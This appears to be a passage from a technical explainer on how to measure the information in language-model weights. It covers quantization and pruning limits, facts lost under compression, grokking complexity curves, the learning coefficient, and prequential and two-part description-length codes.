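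Pruning sets some weights to zero, and the file stores only the others and their positions. If pruning removes three quarters of the weights, the remaining quarter takes up 4 bits per original weight, and recording the positions of those weights takes another 0.8 bits if they are scattered at random. The total of about 4.8 bits is more than 4-bit quantization uses, and pruning usually does more damage. *Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) cites a comparison by Zhou and colleagues on six models with 0.5 to 3.8 billion weights, in which 4-bit quantization reduced accuracy by at most 5.6% and 75% pruning reduced it by up to 48%. Quantization is therefore the better first choice for a researcher who wants the tightest bound.

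### Fix a tolerance, then compress

Turning these methods into a measure takes three steps: choose a test and the largest loss that counts as acceptable, compress the model more and more until it fails the test, and report the smallest size that passed. In symbols,

S(ε) = min { L(w′) : D(w, w′) ≤ ε }

Here L(w′) is the length of a compressed file, D is the difference in behaviour between the compressed model and the original on the chosen test, and ε is the tolerance. Singular learning theory connects the tolerance for rounding to a number called the learning coefficient, but the procedure can be done without the theory. Nobody can try every possible compressed file, so the result is always an upper bound on the minimum length.

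L has to include everything the decoder needs. *Any-Rate* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2026) stores a model in a single file that a device can read at any rate from 2 to 8 bits per weight. The settings between 2 and 4 bits share a lookup table that translates the stored codes back into weights. On an 8-billion-weight Llama model, this table takes 0.21 bits per weight, or about 200 MB. Separate tables for these settings would have taken about 0.8 bits per weight, a large addition to a nominal 2 bits.

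Weights can currently be compressed to about 4 bits each with little loss in average benchmark scores. *Beyond 4 bits* (2026) reports that the best 4-bit methods stay within a fraction of a point of the 16-bit model without retraining. Below 4 bits, accuracy drops sharply. At 2 bits, Lee and colleagues kept an average of 69% of the original accuracy across four language models, which was the best result for a file of this kind. Further training after compression can recover some of the lost accuracy. After such training, a 2-bit version of Phi-4-mini, a model with 3.8 billion weights, scored 63.8 on question answering, compared with 71.0 for the original.

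A 4-bit file can shrink a little more without further loss, because some of its 16 codes are more common than others. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression*, found that two popular quantized formats were still 1.1 to 1.3 times as large as their entropy. At those ratios, the 4.25 GB file in the running example would shrink to between 3.3 and 3.9 GB if compressed to its entropy.

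So removing about three quarters of the original 16 GB has little effect on average benchmark scores. This fits the view that file size partly reflects the storage format. But the 4-bit file still contains more than 30 billion bits, and standard methods can't remove most of those without noticeably harming performance.

### The size depends on the test

Results can be quite different on harder or more detailed tests. Fan and colleagues cite a case in which a 4-bit format cut a model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 56.0% to 36.2%. Scores can fall even at 8 bits. Zhang and colleagues cite a small reasoning model whose average score fell from 48.8% to 44.3%, although that 8-bit version rounded some of the model's intermediate results as well as its weights.

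An average score can also stay the same while the answers change, if as many go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Singh and colleagues describe work by Dutta and colleagues in which a 4-bit version of Llama-2-70B changed 3% to 8% of its answers. Requiring a compressed model to match only the original's score is therefore a much looser standard than requiring the same answers, and it allows a smaller file. The measured loss also depends on how the answers are evaluated. In another study that Singh and colleagues describe, automatic tests in Japanese showed a drop of 1.7% after compression, while human evaluators who looked at answers to realistic prompts reported a drop of 16.0%.

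### Facts that disappear while the loss barely moves

The loss that developers minimize in training is an especially appealing test because it is easy to measure and covers every kind of text. In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) checked how well it tracks factual knowledge. They trained small language models on short biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and gender. They drew these details at random from lists of known length, so they knew exactly how many bits of information the biographies contained. A birth month, for instance, is one of 12, so it contains log₂ 12 ≈ 3.6 bits. If a trained model needs only 1 bit on average to encode the right month, it has stored the other 2.6.

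They trained models of four sizes, from 2.5 to 50 million weights, at five levels of precision. Each model saw every person's facts 1,000 times, and there were more facts than it could store. The low-precision models used rounded weights from the start of training. Their tables for converting tokens to and from numbers used 4 bits, even in the ternary models. The table compares the share of facts that each low-precision model stored with the share stored by a 16-bit model of the same size. The last row compares the ternary models' perplexity with that of the 16-bit models. Perplexity is another way to express the loss, and a perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens.

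| | 2.5M weights | 10M | 25M | 50M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, share of facts | 98% | 94% | 93% | 75% |
| 4-bit | 89% | 69% | 58% | 32% |
| 3-bit | 66% | 47% | 32% | 50% |
| Ternary | 36% | 24% | 9% | 6% |
| Ternary perplexity, relative to 16-bit | 1.39× | 1.41× | 1.58× | 2.88× |

As the ternary models increased in size from 2.5 million to 25 million weights, their perplexity penalty hardly changed, but the share of facts they stored fell from 36% to 9%. Someone who looked only at the loss would think the larger ternary model was about as good a copy as the smaller one. The 50-million-weight column is less reliable because the 8-bit, 4-bit and 3-bit figures each come from a single run.

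Compressing after training was worse. Paudel and Sheshappanavar took 16-bit models with 25 million weights, which stored about 1.7 bits of fact per weight, and compressed them with four standard methods. At 8 bits the models kept nearly everything. At 4 bits, which barely lowers scores on ordinary benchmarks, they lost at least 90% of the measured facts, and below 4 bits they had none left. These tiny models had been filled to capacity, so the result may not carry over to a model with 8 billion weights, but it does show that ordinary benchmarks and tests of stored facts can give almost completely different results.

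The very low figures for ternary models need a correction, however. Paudel and Sheshappanavar found that the 25-million-weight ternary models appeared to store more and more facts during training, then suddenly lose most of them. When they looked at each kind of fact separately, nearly all of the damage was in the birth month, which these models had never learned to predict. In one model, measured before and after such a collapse, the number of bits needed to encode the right month rose from 3.7, about chance level, to 22.7. Its predictions of the birth day, birth year and city were no worse. The model had begun to put almost all of its probability on wrong months, and the measure subtracted the resulting penalty from the model's other knowledge. Paudel and Sheshappanavar accept that it is unsettled how much of the collapse is lost knowledge.

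Changing the training schedule prevented the collapse. The ternary models had spent too long at a medium learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. When the rate stayed high for 90% of the training and then fell quickly, ternary models with 10, 25 and 50 million weights all stored about a quarter as many facts as the 16-bit models. At the two larger sizes, this figure held under three scoring methods. It's probably the fairest estimate of how much ternary weights reduced storage in this experiment.

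With this better schedule, the 25-million-weight models stored 1.64 bits of factual information per weight when each weight took up 16 bits, and 1.23 when each took up 4. Each bit of the 4-bit file therefore held about three times as much of this information as a bit of the 16-bit file.

### Words that a model can use but not define

Singh and colleagues tested 27 full-sized models, with 0.35 to 14 billion weights, in the compressed versions that people download to run on their own computers. They tested most of the models at several levels of compression, down to about 2.6 bits per weight. The test used 429 rare English words, such as "gasconade" and "recondite". For each word, a model had to write three sentences containing it and, separately, a one-sentence definition. A program compared the definitions with a list of synonyms, and two other language models graded every definition as a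 check.

At 2.6 bits, three versions broke down entirely, and one of them produced little but strings of digits and fragments of different scripts. Among the rest, the models with fewer than 2 billion weights lost between 20% and 67% of their correct definitions, though they were usually still much better at putting the words into sentences. Most models with around 3 billion weights or more lost 14% or less. The seven working versions with 7 to 10 billion weights, the closest in size to the running example, lost at most 9%.

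Granite-4.0-H-1B, a model with a billion weights, is the clearest case in the middle group. At full precision it correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song. At 2.6 bits it said "dirge" wasn't a recognized English word but still used it in sentences, including one that began "We decided to take a dirge through Europe". Over the whole list, its success at including the words in sentences fell by 2%, while its correct definitions fell by 44%. On a separate list of 100 common words, its correct definitions fell by only 12%, which could be chance, so the difficulty of defining words doesn't fully explain the larger drop.

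No one could have inferred this from perplexity, which rose by 47.6% in the compressed Granite model and by 44.7% in a compressed Qwen model with 7 billion weights, even though the Qwen model lost only 3.6% of its definitions. Perplexity did rise most in the models that compression damaged most, but a user can't tell from it how much a particular model has lost, or what.

The results suggest that, at least in small models, compression first destroys information that appeared rarely in the training data. The evidence on larger models is mixed. Singh and colleagues cite work by Wu and colleagues on three models with 8 or 9 billion weights, in which compression harmed answers about well-known people and things more than answers about obscure ones.

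### Which compressed size to use

| Question | Size that answers it | For the 8-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| How much space does the exact file need? | Lossless size | About 11.2 GB |
| Do the weights contain patterns that an ordinary compressor can find? | Ideal lossless size, compared with random numbers | 10.6 GB, against 10.5 GB for noise |
| How much precision do average benchmark scores need? | Smallest quantized file that keeps the scores | About 4 GB |
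| How much precision does one skill need? | Smallest quantized file that passes a test of that skill | Perhaps 2.6 GB for defining rare words, if a 9% loss is acceptable |
| How long is the shortest program with the same behaviour? | None of these, which are all upper bounds | Unknown |

The gap between the last row and the others can be very large. Even if the addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied still worked with its weights rounded to 2 bits each, its file would be about five times as long as a plain table of all its answers. Quantization removes unneeded digits from the weights but doesn't replace the network's algorithm with a shorter one.

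A compressed size is misleading if the test resembles the calibration data too closely. Jiang, Chen and Tian (2026), in *When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization*, improved 2-bit models by adding calibration examples of the tasks on which the models had lost the most. The gains were mostly on the kinds of task in the calibration data. Examples with the wrong answer marked as correct gave about 90% of the same improvement, so the models probably weren't learning answers from them. More likely, the examples steered the rounding errors away from whatever those tasks rely on. A 2-bit model that passes such a test may have become much worse at other tasks, and the only way to find out is to test it on tasks that weren't used in the compression. Jiang and colleagues also found that a smaller error in the layers' outputs didn't reliably mean better accuracy, so measuring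 that error can't replace testing the model's behaviour.

An estimate of how small a model can be made may also be too large, because a failure can be due to the compressor. Singh and colleagues tested two versions of Llama-3.2-1B from different providers, both compressed to the same nominal level. One lost 61% of its definitions and the other lost 44%. A claim that a model can't be made smaller should therefore be tested with at least two compressors.

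## Measures that stand in for program length

Two networks with the same layout and number format have files of the same size, even if one has learned a lookup table and the other a general rule. The addition network of Nanda and colleagues took up the same number of bits before and after it went from memorizing its training pairs to using a rule that works for every pair, so a better stand-in for program length has to change as the network learns.

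### The complexity curve in grokking

One candidate is the smallest compressed size at which a network still performs within a fixed tolerance. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) tracked this size as they trained small transformers on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113, using 20% or 30% of the possible equations. At each checkpoint they rounded the weights and, where it saved space, replaced a table of weights with the product of two thinner tables. A 128-by-512 table holds 65,536 numbers, but a 128-by-10 table and a 10-by-512 table together hold only about 6,400. A search program tried different amounts of both simplifications and rejected any version whose loss on the training data had changed by more than the tolerance. It compressed the rest with bzip2, an ordinary file compressor, and the size of the smallest file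 was the estimate.

The estimate rose while the networks memorized the training equations and fell as they began to solve new ones. Other networks that DeMoss and colleagues trained without weight decay or any similar penalty memorized the equations but never solved new ones, and their estimates stayed high. Compressing the original weights with bzip2 gave sizes that were 30 to 40 times as large and barely changed during training, because randomness left over from the starting weights and from training dominated the file.

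The curve is good evidence that memorized answers take up more room in the weights than a general rule does, but how clearly the curve appears depends on the compressor. The main experiment used a penalty that pushes tables of weights towards the thin form that this compressor exploits. With rounding alone, the estimates were about twice as high, and the rise and fall disappeared for addition and subtraction in networks with ordinary weight decay. The tolerance was also loose, since it allowed the loss to change by 1 when guessing among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.7, but the curve had the same shape at other tolerances.

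The estimates are also far too high to be program lengths. According to one theorem, a network's error rate on new examples very probably exceeds its error rate on the training examples by at most about √(K/2n), where K is the network's complexity and n is the number of training examples. For a network trained on 20% of the equations, or about 2,550 examples, this limits the error rate on new examples only if K is below a few thousand bits. The 72-bit Python expression for modular addition is well below that threshold, but none of the compressed networks were below it.

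### Estimates from small patterns

Another approach looks up the complexity of small patterns in a table. To build the table, researchers ran huge numbers of very simple programs and counted how often each pattern of binary digits came out. A pattern that makes up a share p of the outputs gets an estimate of −log₂ p bits, on the principle that patterns with short programs come up more often. The largest patterns in the table are squares of 4 × 4 digits. The block decomposition method cuts larger objects into such squares. For each distinct square, it adds the estimate from the table and the logarithm of n, the number of times the square occurs:

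C = Σ [ C(square) + log₂ n ]

*Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which Sakabe and colleagues applied the method to networks with two-valued weights. The estimate followed training more closely than entropy-based measures did. The 2026 paper extends the method to ordinary weights and calls the result QuBD, for quantized block decomposition. QuBD rounds each weight, typically to 8 bits, and sorts the bits into eight layers called bit-planes, one for each bit position. The top bit-plane, for example, holds the most significant bit of every weight. QuBD then adds up the estimates for all the bit-planes and divides the sum by the same sum for random numbers, so noise scores about 1.

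In image classifiers with 0.6 to 13.7 million weights, the score fell as more training data made the networks more accurate. In one network, it rose again when the network began to overfit, that is, to fit quirks of the training examples. In a grokking experiment on arithmetic modulo 97, the score stayed high while the network failed on new examples, fell when the network succeeded on them, and then kept falling. It also fell during the training of Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights. Neither the compressor gzip nor the older block method, applied to weights reduced to one bit each, showed a clear relation to learning.

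These results don't show that QuBD measures program length. In the running example, each bit-plane would have 8 billion bits, or 500 million squares, but only 2^16 = 65,536 different squares are possible. In a plane of pure noise, each one would occur about 7,600 times. Even if the table assigned 100 bits to every distinct square, the total would be about 7 million bits, and 8 billion coin tosses almost certainly have no description that short. The total is so low because the formula counts the squares but doesn't record their positions. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues analyse this problem, which they call saturation, and argue that comparisons between scores remain informative.

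QuBD also misses any regularity that doesn't show up in small squares. For example, it scores a network's starting weights as noise, even though a short random-number generator can reproduce them. For a language model, training almost certainly makes the exact weight file more complex, even as its QuBD score falls.

It is less clear whether the score reflects how the weights are arranged or only how common each value is. In a test on artificial data, Bakhtiarifard and colleagues shuffled an ordered list of a million symbols, and QuBD registered the change better than the other estimators did. But the order of a network's hidden units is arbitrary, so which weights share a square is largely arbitrary too. A few very large positive weights can also make the top bit-plane simple by stretching the range, so that nearly all the other weights fall in the lower half and have the same top bit. Clipping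 the extreme weights made little difference, which is evidence against this explanation. Comparing each trained network with a shuffled copy of its own weights would test the effect of arrangement more directly than comparing it with random numbers.

At present, QuBD is best understood as a measure of local regularity, and it can be useful as one. In five image classifiers, only about the top five of 16 bit-planes scored clearly below noise. The same classifiers lost little accuracy when Bakhtiarifard and colleagues rounded the models' weights to 4–6 bits.

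### Small weights and short programs

Weight decay drove the addition network from memorization to a general rule, which suggests using the size of the weights as a measure of complexity. This works badly for any particular network because, as DeMoss and colleagues point out, a network whose weights are all 10 isn't more complex than one whose weights are all 1. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, avoids this problem by using the network with the smallest weights among all those that compute a given function.

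The theorem covers looped networks, which apply the same layers again and again until an output signals that they have finished. Their memory grows by one position at every step, and their weights are multiples of a fixed step δ, up to a fixed maximum. For any computable function f that gives an output for every input, and any p ≥ 1,

min ‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

Here ‖θ‖ₚᵖ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, each raised to the power p. With p = 2 it is the sum of squares, which weight decay keeps small. The symbol ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. If every nonzero weight is δ or −δ, the left side is the number of nonzero weights.

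The proof converts between networks and programs in both directions. A network with N nonzero weights has at most N units that receive any input, and a program can leave out the other units. For each nonzero weight, the program uses about log₂ N bits to list its position and a few more for the row and the value. Including an interpreter of constant length, the program takes about N log₂ N bits. A function of complexity K(f) therefore needs at least about K(f)/log₂ K(f) nonzero weights.

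In the other direction, Musat takes the shortest program for f and encodes it in the positions of the nonzero weights in a table that is almost entirely zeros. There are so many ways to choose a few cells from a large table that each nonzero weight can carry nearly log₂ K(f) bits. A small circuit loops over the cells and copies the program into the network's memory, and another small circuit runs the program.

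The theorem supports the idea that a penalty on large weights favours short programs. Musat also shows that, for very complex tasks and a penalty of the right strength, the best possible weights compress the data about as well as the best two-part code that measures models by K. But the proof doesn't show that training finds these weights. As far as Musat could establish, random weights don't favour short programs. As looped networks with independent random weights grow, either they almost never have a small norm or they almost never produce any output.

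The result also holds only in the limit. For a program of 32 billion bits, roughly the length of the running example's 4-bit file, the formula gives 0.9 billion nonzero weights, while Musat's construction needs about 2.2 billion. The table that holds them would have 26 million rows and 26 million columns, or about 690 trillion cells, nearly all of them zero. A network can therefore have nearly the smallest possible norm and still need a very large file. Finally, a single pass through an ordinary transformer doesn't loop, although Musat cites related work that connects the weights of networks without loops to the size of logic circuits.

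### Optimal codes and the search for short solutions

Shaw and colleagues designed a two-part code. They wanted a probability distribution over weight settings under which every computable function f has at least one network that takes about K(f) bits to encode. On any dataset, the total length would then be within a constant of what any other two-part code could achieve.

Shaw and colleagues used a compiler to set most of a transformer's weights so that the network works as a universal computer. The program goes into extra positions at the start of the input, whose contents also count as weights, and describing the network takes as many bits as its program. A finite transformer can run only programs that fit its number of layers and positions, so the guarantee on description length applies to a family of increasingly large transformers. The researchers call codes with this guarantee asymptotically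 optimal.

This code doesn't help in ordinary training because it gives nearly all weight settings a probability of zero. Shaw and colleagues therefore built a smoother one, which uses fewer bits for weights that cluster around a few shared values or don't have to be precise. They proved that it can give the same guarantee, then tested it on parity, which means deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. A network that started from weights they had constructed by hand took about 870 bits to encode and answered correctly for all the longer strings in the test.

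Training from random weights with the same code ended at 2.8 million bits, more than 3,000 times as many as the short solution. This network got every training string right but only 60% of the longer ones, where guessing would get about half. An ordinary training method got 56%. The code correctly ranks the short solution above the long one, but training doesn't find the short one. One possible reason, suggested by a smaller experiment, is that the separate clusters of weight values merge into one during training, so the weights take more bits to send.

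### The learning coefficient

The learning coefficient describes the weights that training did reach. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different weight settings can compute the same thing. Take all the weight settings near the trained ones whose loss is at most ε higher. The volume V of this region shrinks as ε shrinks, and for small ε it follows the law

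V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. The whole number m, called the multiplicity, makes a much smaller correction, and c is a constant.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives an example with two weights, u and v, and a loss of (u + v)². Raising u and lowering v by the same amount doesn't change the loss, so the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and λ is 1/2. If the loss were u² + v², the region would be a disc whose area is proportional to ε, and λ would be 1. In simple cases like these, each direction in which the loss rises as a square adds 1/2 to λ, each direction in which it rises only as a fourth power adds 1/4, and each direction in which it stays the same adds nothing. So λ is at most half the number of weights, which is 4 billion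 for the running example.

A larger region takes fewer bits to describe because the sender only has to identify the region, and any point in it will do. A region that takes up a quarter of all possible weight settings needs 2 bits, and one that takes up a millionth needs about 20. The number of bits is −log₂ of the region's share, which grows roughly as λ log₂(1/ε). Making the tolerance 100 times as strict therefore adds 3.3 bits for the strip and 6.6 for the disc.

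The best tolerance depends on the amount of data. With n examples to encode, an extra loss of ε on each adds about nε bits to the message. Once ε is around 1/n, a stricter tolerance can save only about a bit of data, while the weights keep getting more expensive. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, turned this reasoning into a theorem about redundancy, the number of bits that a code uses beyond an ideal code based on the true source of the data. They proved that there is a two-part code with redundancy

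R = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded as n grows

If the data fixed every weight of the running example, λ would be 4 billion. With a billion training examples, log₂ n is about 30, so the leading term would be 120 billion bits, or 15 GB, which happens to be close to the raw file size. Every direction in which the weights can move freely lowers this number. The theorem assumes that the examples are independent and that the network can match their source exactly. Urdshals and colleagues call the independence assumption a severe weakness for language.

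Unlike file size, λ can distinguish between two solutions in the same architecture. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) derived formulas for λ in two-layer networks that square the values in their hidden layer and learn addition modulo p. Under their assumptions, each distinct hidden unit in use adds (3p − 1)/2 to λ, which is 169 for p = 113. In a network with 200 hidden units, λ would be 3,380 for a solution that uses 20 of them and 33,800 for one that uses them all. They describe grokking as a move from a memorizing solution with a higher λ to a general one with a lower λ, and estimates of λ during training followed the onset of generalization. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), cites evidence that λ can also distinguish networks trained under different settings when their losses are similar.

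### Tests on the Pythia models

Nobody can calculate λ for a large language model, so researchers estimate it. They let the weights wander at random from their trained values, with a pull towards low loss and another towards the starting point, and multiply the average rise in loss by a constant. Urdshals and colleagues did this for Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints, at sizes from 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. They also rounded each checkpoint's weights to fewer and fewer levels until the loss had risen by 0.5. A less formal version of their theory predicts the precision at which a model with d weights reaches a given tolerance:

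bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

Checkpoints with higher estimates of λ needed more levels. Over long stretches of training, the relation was close to linear, with an R² of about 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit.

The fit is weaker evidence than you would think from that number. It leaves out some checkpoints. In most of the models, the estimate of λ rises throughout training, and the number of levels needed tends to rise too, so plotting the number of levels against training time instead of λ gives a similar curve. The tolerance was also generous, since a 0.5 rise in loss multiplies perplexity by 1.65.

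The estimates can't be right as absolute numbers. They are in the hundreds for models with up to billions of weights, which Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. In the running example, a λ of 500 would make the leading term of the redundancy 15,000 bits, or less than 2 kB. Urdshals and colleagues used a constant of 30, so an estimate of 100 means that the sampled weights had an average loss 3.3 higher than the trained ones. That multiplies perplexity by 28, so the samples came from far outside the region in which the model works.

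Ji and colleagues describe the same fault. The standard settings moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, while a pull toward the original weights strong enough to preserve the predictions determined the result by itself. They instead restricted their samples to a region where Pythia-1B's predictions on a bracket-matching task were preserved. For each of the model's 144 components, they measured how steeply the loss rises when its weights change and how much the predictions change when the component is removed. Changes in these two measures between neighbouring checkpoints had a median correlation of 0.51, largely because both followed a trend shared by the whole model.

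There is some support for using the learning coefficient to compare checkpoints of the same model, but none yet for using it to state how many bits a large model needs.

### Short programs and robust ones

Even an exact value of λ wouldn't be a program length. In Bayesian learning, which weighs every setting of the network's parameters by how well it fits the data, a solution with a lower λ has an advantage over others that fit equally well. Murfet (2024) argues in *Simple versus Short* that short programs aren't the only ones that get this advantage.

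Murfet's example is a universal computer that reads a program many times as it runs, with a small chance of misreading a symbol each time. A symbol normally adds at most 1/2 to λ. If the program still gives the right answer after any s misreadings of that symbol, the symbol adds at most 1/(s + 2). Bayesian learning can therefore favour a program that corrects errors over one that doesn't, even if both are equally long and fit the data equally well.

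A preference for lower λ might even favour a longer program. If the contributions add up, 100 unprotected symbols could give a λ of 50, while 140 symbols that each tolerate one misreading would give at most 47.

This is compatible with the theorem of Urdshals and colleagues, on which Murfet also worked. Their two-part code gives its shortest codewords to solutions that tolerate imprecise weights. A program can tolerate errors because it is short and has few symbols to get wrong, or because it repeats a calculation several times and takes a majority vote, which requires extra code and time. Murfet suggests that "backup heads" in transformers, which take over when another attention head stops working, may be an example of such error correction. It is unknown whether training favours this kind of error correction.

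## Counting the training data and the training recipe

The measures so far all start from the finished weights. But a network can also compress data, and anyone with the training data and code can reproduce its weights. Researchers have used both facts to count the bits in a network.

### Adding the weights to the bill

The length of a two-part code includes the model as well as the data it encodes. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) calculated this total for language models of the time, using each model's predictions to compress the first 1 GB of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia. The paper's raw compression rate is the compressed size of the text divided by its original size. The adjusted rate adds the weights, at 2 bytes each, to the compressed size before dividing.

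| Compressor | Raw rate | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| LZMA2 | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| Small transformer, 3.2 million weights | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion weights | 11.3% | 211.3% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 8.9% | 1,408.9% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3% | 14,008.3% |

The ordinary compression programs gzip and LZMA2 take up a few kilobytes at most, so counting their size makes no visible difference to their results. Llama 2 compresses the text to 89 MB, but the receiver also needs the model's 14 GB of weights to decompress it.

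A transformer whose weights take up only 6.4 MB has the best adjusted rate. It had trained on the first tenth of the same text, but the comparison is still fair because the adjusted rate counts the size of the weights, including anything they have memorized. Delétang and colleagues also trained transformers of other sizes and found that the best model size grows with the amount of text. Beyond that size, extra weights take up more space than they save.

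The adjusted rate is a harsh test for a large model because it counts the model's full size against a single gigabyte of text, even though the model can do more than compress that text. The largest Chinchilla model, which trained mainly on text, also compressed images to 48.0% of their original size and recorded speech to 21.0%. The corresponding figures were 58.5% for PNG, a format designed for images, and 30.3% for FLAC, which is designed for sound.

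### When the file pays for itself

The raw rates are enough to work out how much text the 16 GB file in the running example must compress before it pays for itself. Nearly every character of English text takes up one byte, or 8 bits. LZMA2's rate of 23.0% is therefore 1.84 bits per character, and Llama 2's rate of 8.9% is 0.71. If the running example predicts text as well as Llama 2, it saves 1.13 bits per character compared with LZMA2. The weights cost 128 billion bits, so the break-even point is

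128 billion ÷ 1.13 ≈ 113 billion characters

or about 113 GB of text. Compared with gzip, which needs 2.58 bits per character, it is 68 GB. A 4-bit version of the model that predicted equally well would break even with LZMA2 at about 30 GB.

These figures are rough. Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, and if the running example's did too, it would save less on unfamiliar text and break even later. But Delétang and colleagues split the text into 2,048-byte pieces and compressed each one without context from the others. With more context, the models would probably have compressed it better.

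Larger models need much more text before their better compression makes up for the size of their weights. The 70-billion-weight Chinchilla takes up 126 GB more than the 7-billion-weight version, and its raw compression rate is 8.3% instead of 10.2%. Its total, including the weights, is shorter only for texts of more than 6.6 terabytes.

A model's own training set can easily be large enough for the model to save more space than its weights take up. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 tokens of training data per weight, a common rule for making good use of computing time. For the running example, that is 160 billion tokens, or about 640 GB of text at four characters per token. LZMA2 would compress this text to about 147 GB. The model would compress it to about 57 GB, and adding the 16 GB of weights brings the total to 73 GB, about half the LZMA2 size.

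### Training in parallel

The sender doesn't have to transmit the weights if the receiver can train the same network. This is the idea behind the prequential code. *Unifying Two Types of Scaling Laws* (Wan, 2025) goes through the steps for a language model.

The sender first transmits the training code and its random seeds, which both sides use to set up identical untrained networks. The network gives a probability for every possible first token. The sender uses these probabilities to encode the actual token, by dividing an interval as described earlier, and then trains on that token. The receiver's copy gives the same probabilities, so the receiver can decode the token and train on it in the same way. This keeps the two networks identical, and both sides repeat the process for each remaining token. At the end the receiver has the whole text and the trained weights, although the message contained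 only the encoded text, the training code with its seeds, and the number of steps.

A very simple learner shows how the bits add up. Suppose it reads a string of 0s and 1s and gives the next digit a probability of (ones so far + 1)/(digits so far + 2) of being a 1. If the string contains only 1s, the probabilities it gives them are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. The product of the first n probabilities is 1/(n + 1), so encoding a string of 1,000 ones takes log₂ 1,001 ≈ 10 bits. The first digit takes one bit, and the last takes about a thousandth of a bit.

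*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that the length of this code depends on the learning algorithm. The code has no term for the number of weights, so a large network that learns quickly can have a shorter code than a small one that learns slowly.

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, compared this code with others on two sets of images. MNIST has 60,000 handwritten digits for training, and CIFAR10 has 50,000 small photographs in ten categories. The receiver has the images but not the labels. Without a network, each label takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. The table gives the total lengths in thousands of bits.

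| Code | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| No network | 199 | 166 |
| Two-part code, 32-bit weights | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Two-part code, compressed weights | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Variational code | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Prequential code | 4.1 | 45.3 |

The figures for the two-part codes are minimums because they cover only the weights. The variational code describes each weight by a bell curve instead of an exact value, so a weight that doesn't need to be precise takes few bits.

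The two-part codes make these networks look like very poor compressors. For CIFAR10, even the compressed weights take more than 80 times as many bits as a plain list of the labels. The prequential code shortens the CIFAR10 list to 27% of its length and the MNIST list to 2%, using networks that also classify new images well. This code also describes the networks themselves, since someone who has the MNIST images can rebuild the trained network from about 4,100 bits plus the training code and a seed.

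The prequential code uses many bits per label at the start, when the network has seen too little data to predict well. On CIFAR10, the best network needed fewer bits per label than uniform guessing after 1,000 examples, but its total number of bits did not drop below that of uniform guessing until 5,000 examples.

### The random-label test

A network can fit every training label even if the labels are random, so a good fit to the training data doesn't prove that it has found a pattern. Blier and Ollivier tested whether description length distinguishes the two cases. They trained a network on MNIST to minimize the variational code, once with the true labels and once with random ones. With the true labels, the total description length fell below 199,000 bits, about half of which described the weights. With random labels, the total settled at the length needed to encode the labels without a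 network, and the weights contained no information about the labels.

Another code would be very unlikely to do much better. Blier and Ollivier prove that, for random labels, the chance that any given code saves more than δ + 1 bits is at most 2^(−δ), using the same kind of counting argument that shows most strings can't be compressed. The chance of saving more than 11 of the 199,000 bits is therefore less than one in a thousand. An ordinary network that has memorized random labels holds them in its weights, but describing those weights takes at least about as many bits as listing the labels. The prequential code doesn't save bits either, because memorizing random labels doesn't help predict the next one.

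### The recipe as an upper bound

As noted earlier, the training code, the data and the seed together determine the weights. This gives an upper bound on the complexity of any weight file w:

K(w) ≤ length of training code + K(training data) + length of seed + constant

The bound describes a process rather than its result, much as a genome describes how to build a brain rather than listing its connections. How useful the bound is depends mostly on the data.

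The training data for the network that learned addition modulo 113 come from a formula, so a training program of perhaps 5,000 bytes, or 40,000 bits, could generate the examples and reproduce all 3.6 million bits of the weights. The program would also be less than half as long as the table of answers.

For a language model, the training recipe is usually longer than the weight file. The training text of the running example takes up about 57 GB even when compressed with the finished model, and the prequential code is longer still because predictions are worse early in training. Qiu and colleagues found that the prequential codes for models with 100 million weights, each trained on 2 billion tokens, were longer than the weights stored at 32 bits each. The recipe is short only for a receiver who already has the text, so anyone stating how much information a language model's weights contain needs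 to specify whether the receiver has the training data.

The recipe also fails if the receiver's hardware doesn't give exactly the same results. Computers round numbers after each addition, so the order of additions matters. In BF16, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 twice still gives 256, while adding the two 1s together first gives 258. The chips that train large networks split long sums among many processors and can combine the parts in a different order on each run. A difference in one weight soon affects others, and the receiver ends up with a different network. The sender must either fix the order in advance or record how the arithmetic turned out, and this record adds to the length.

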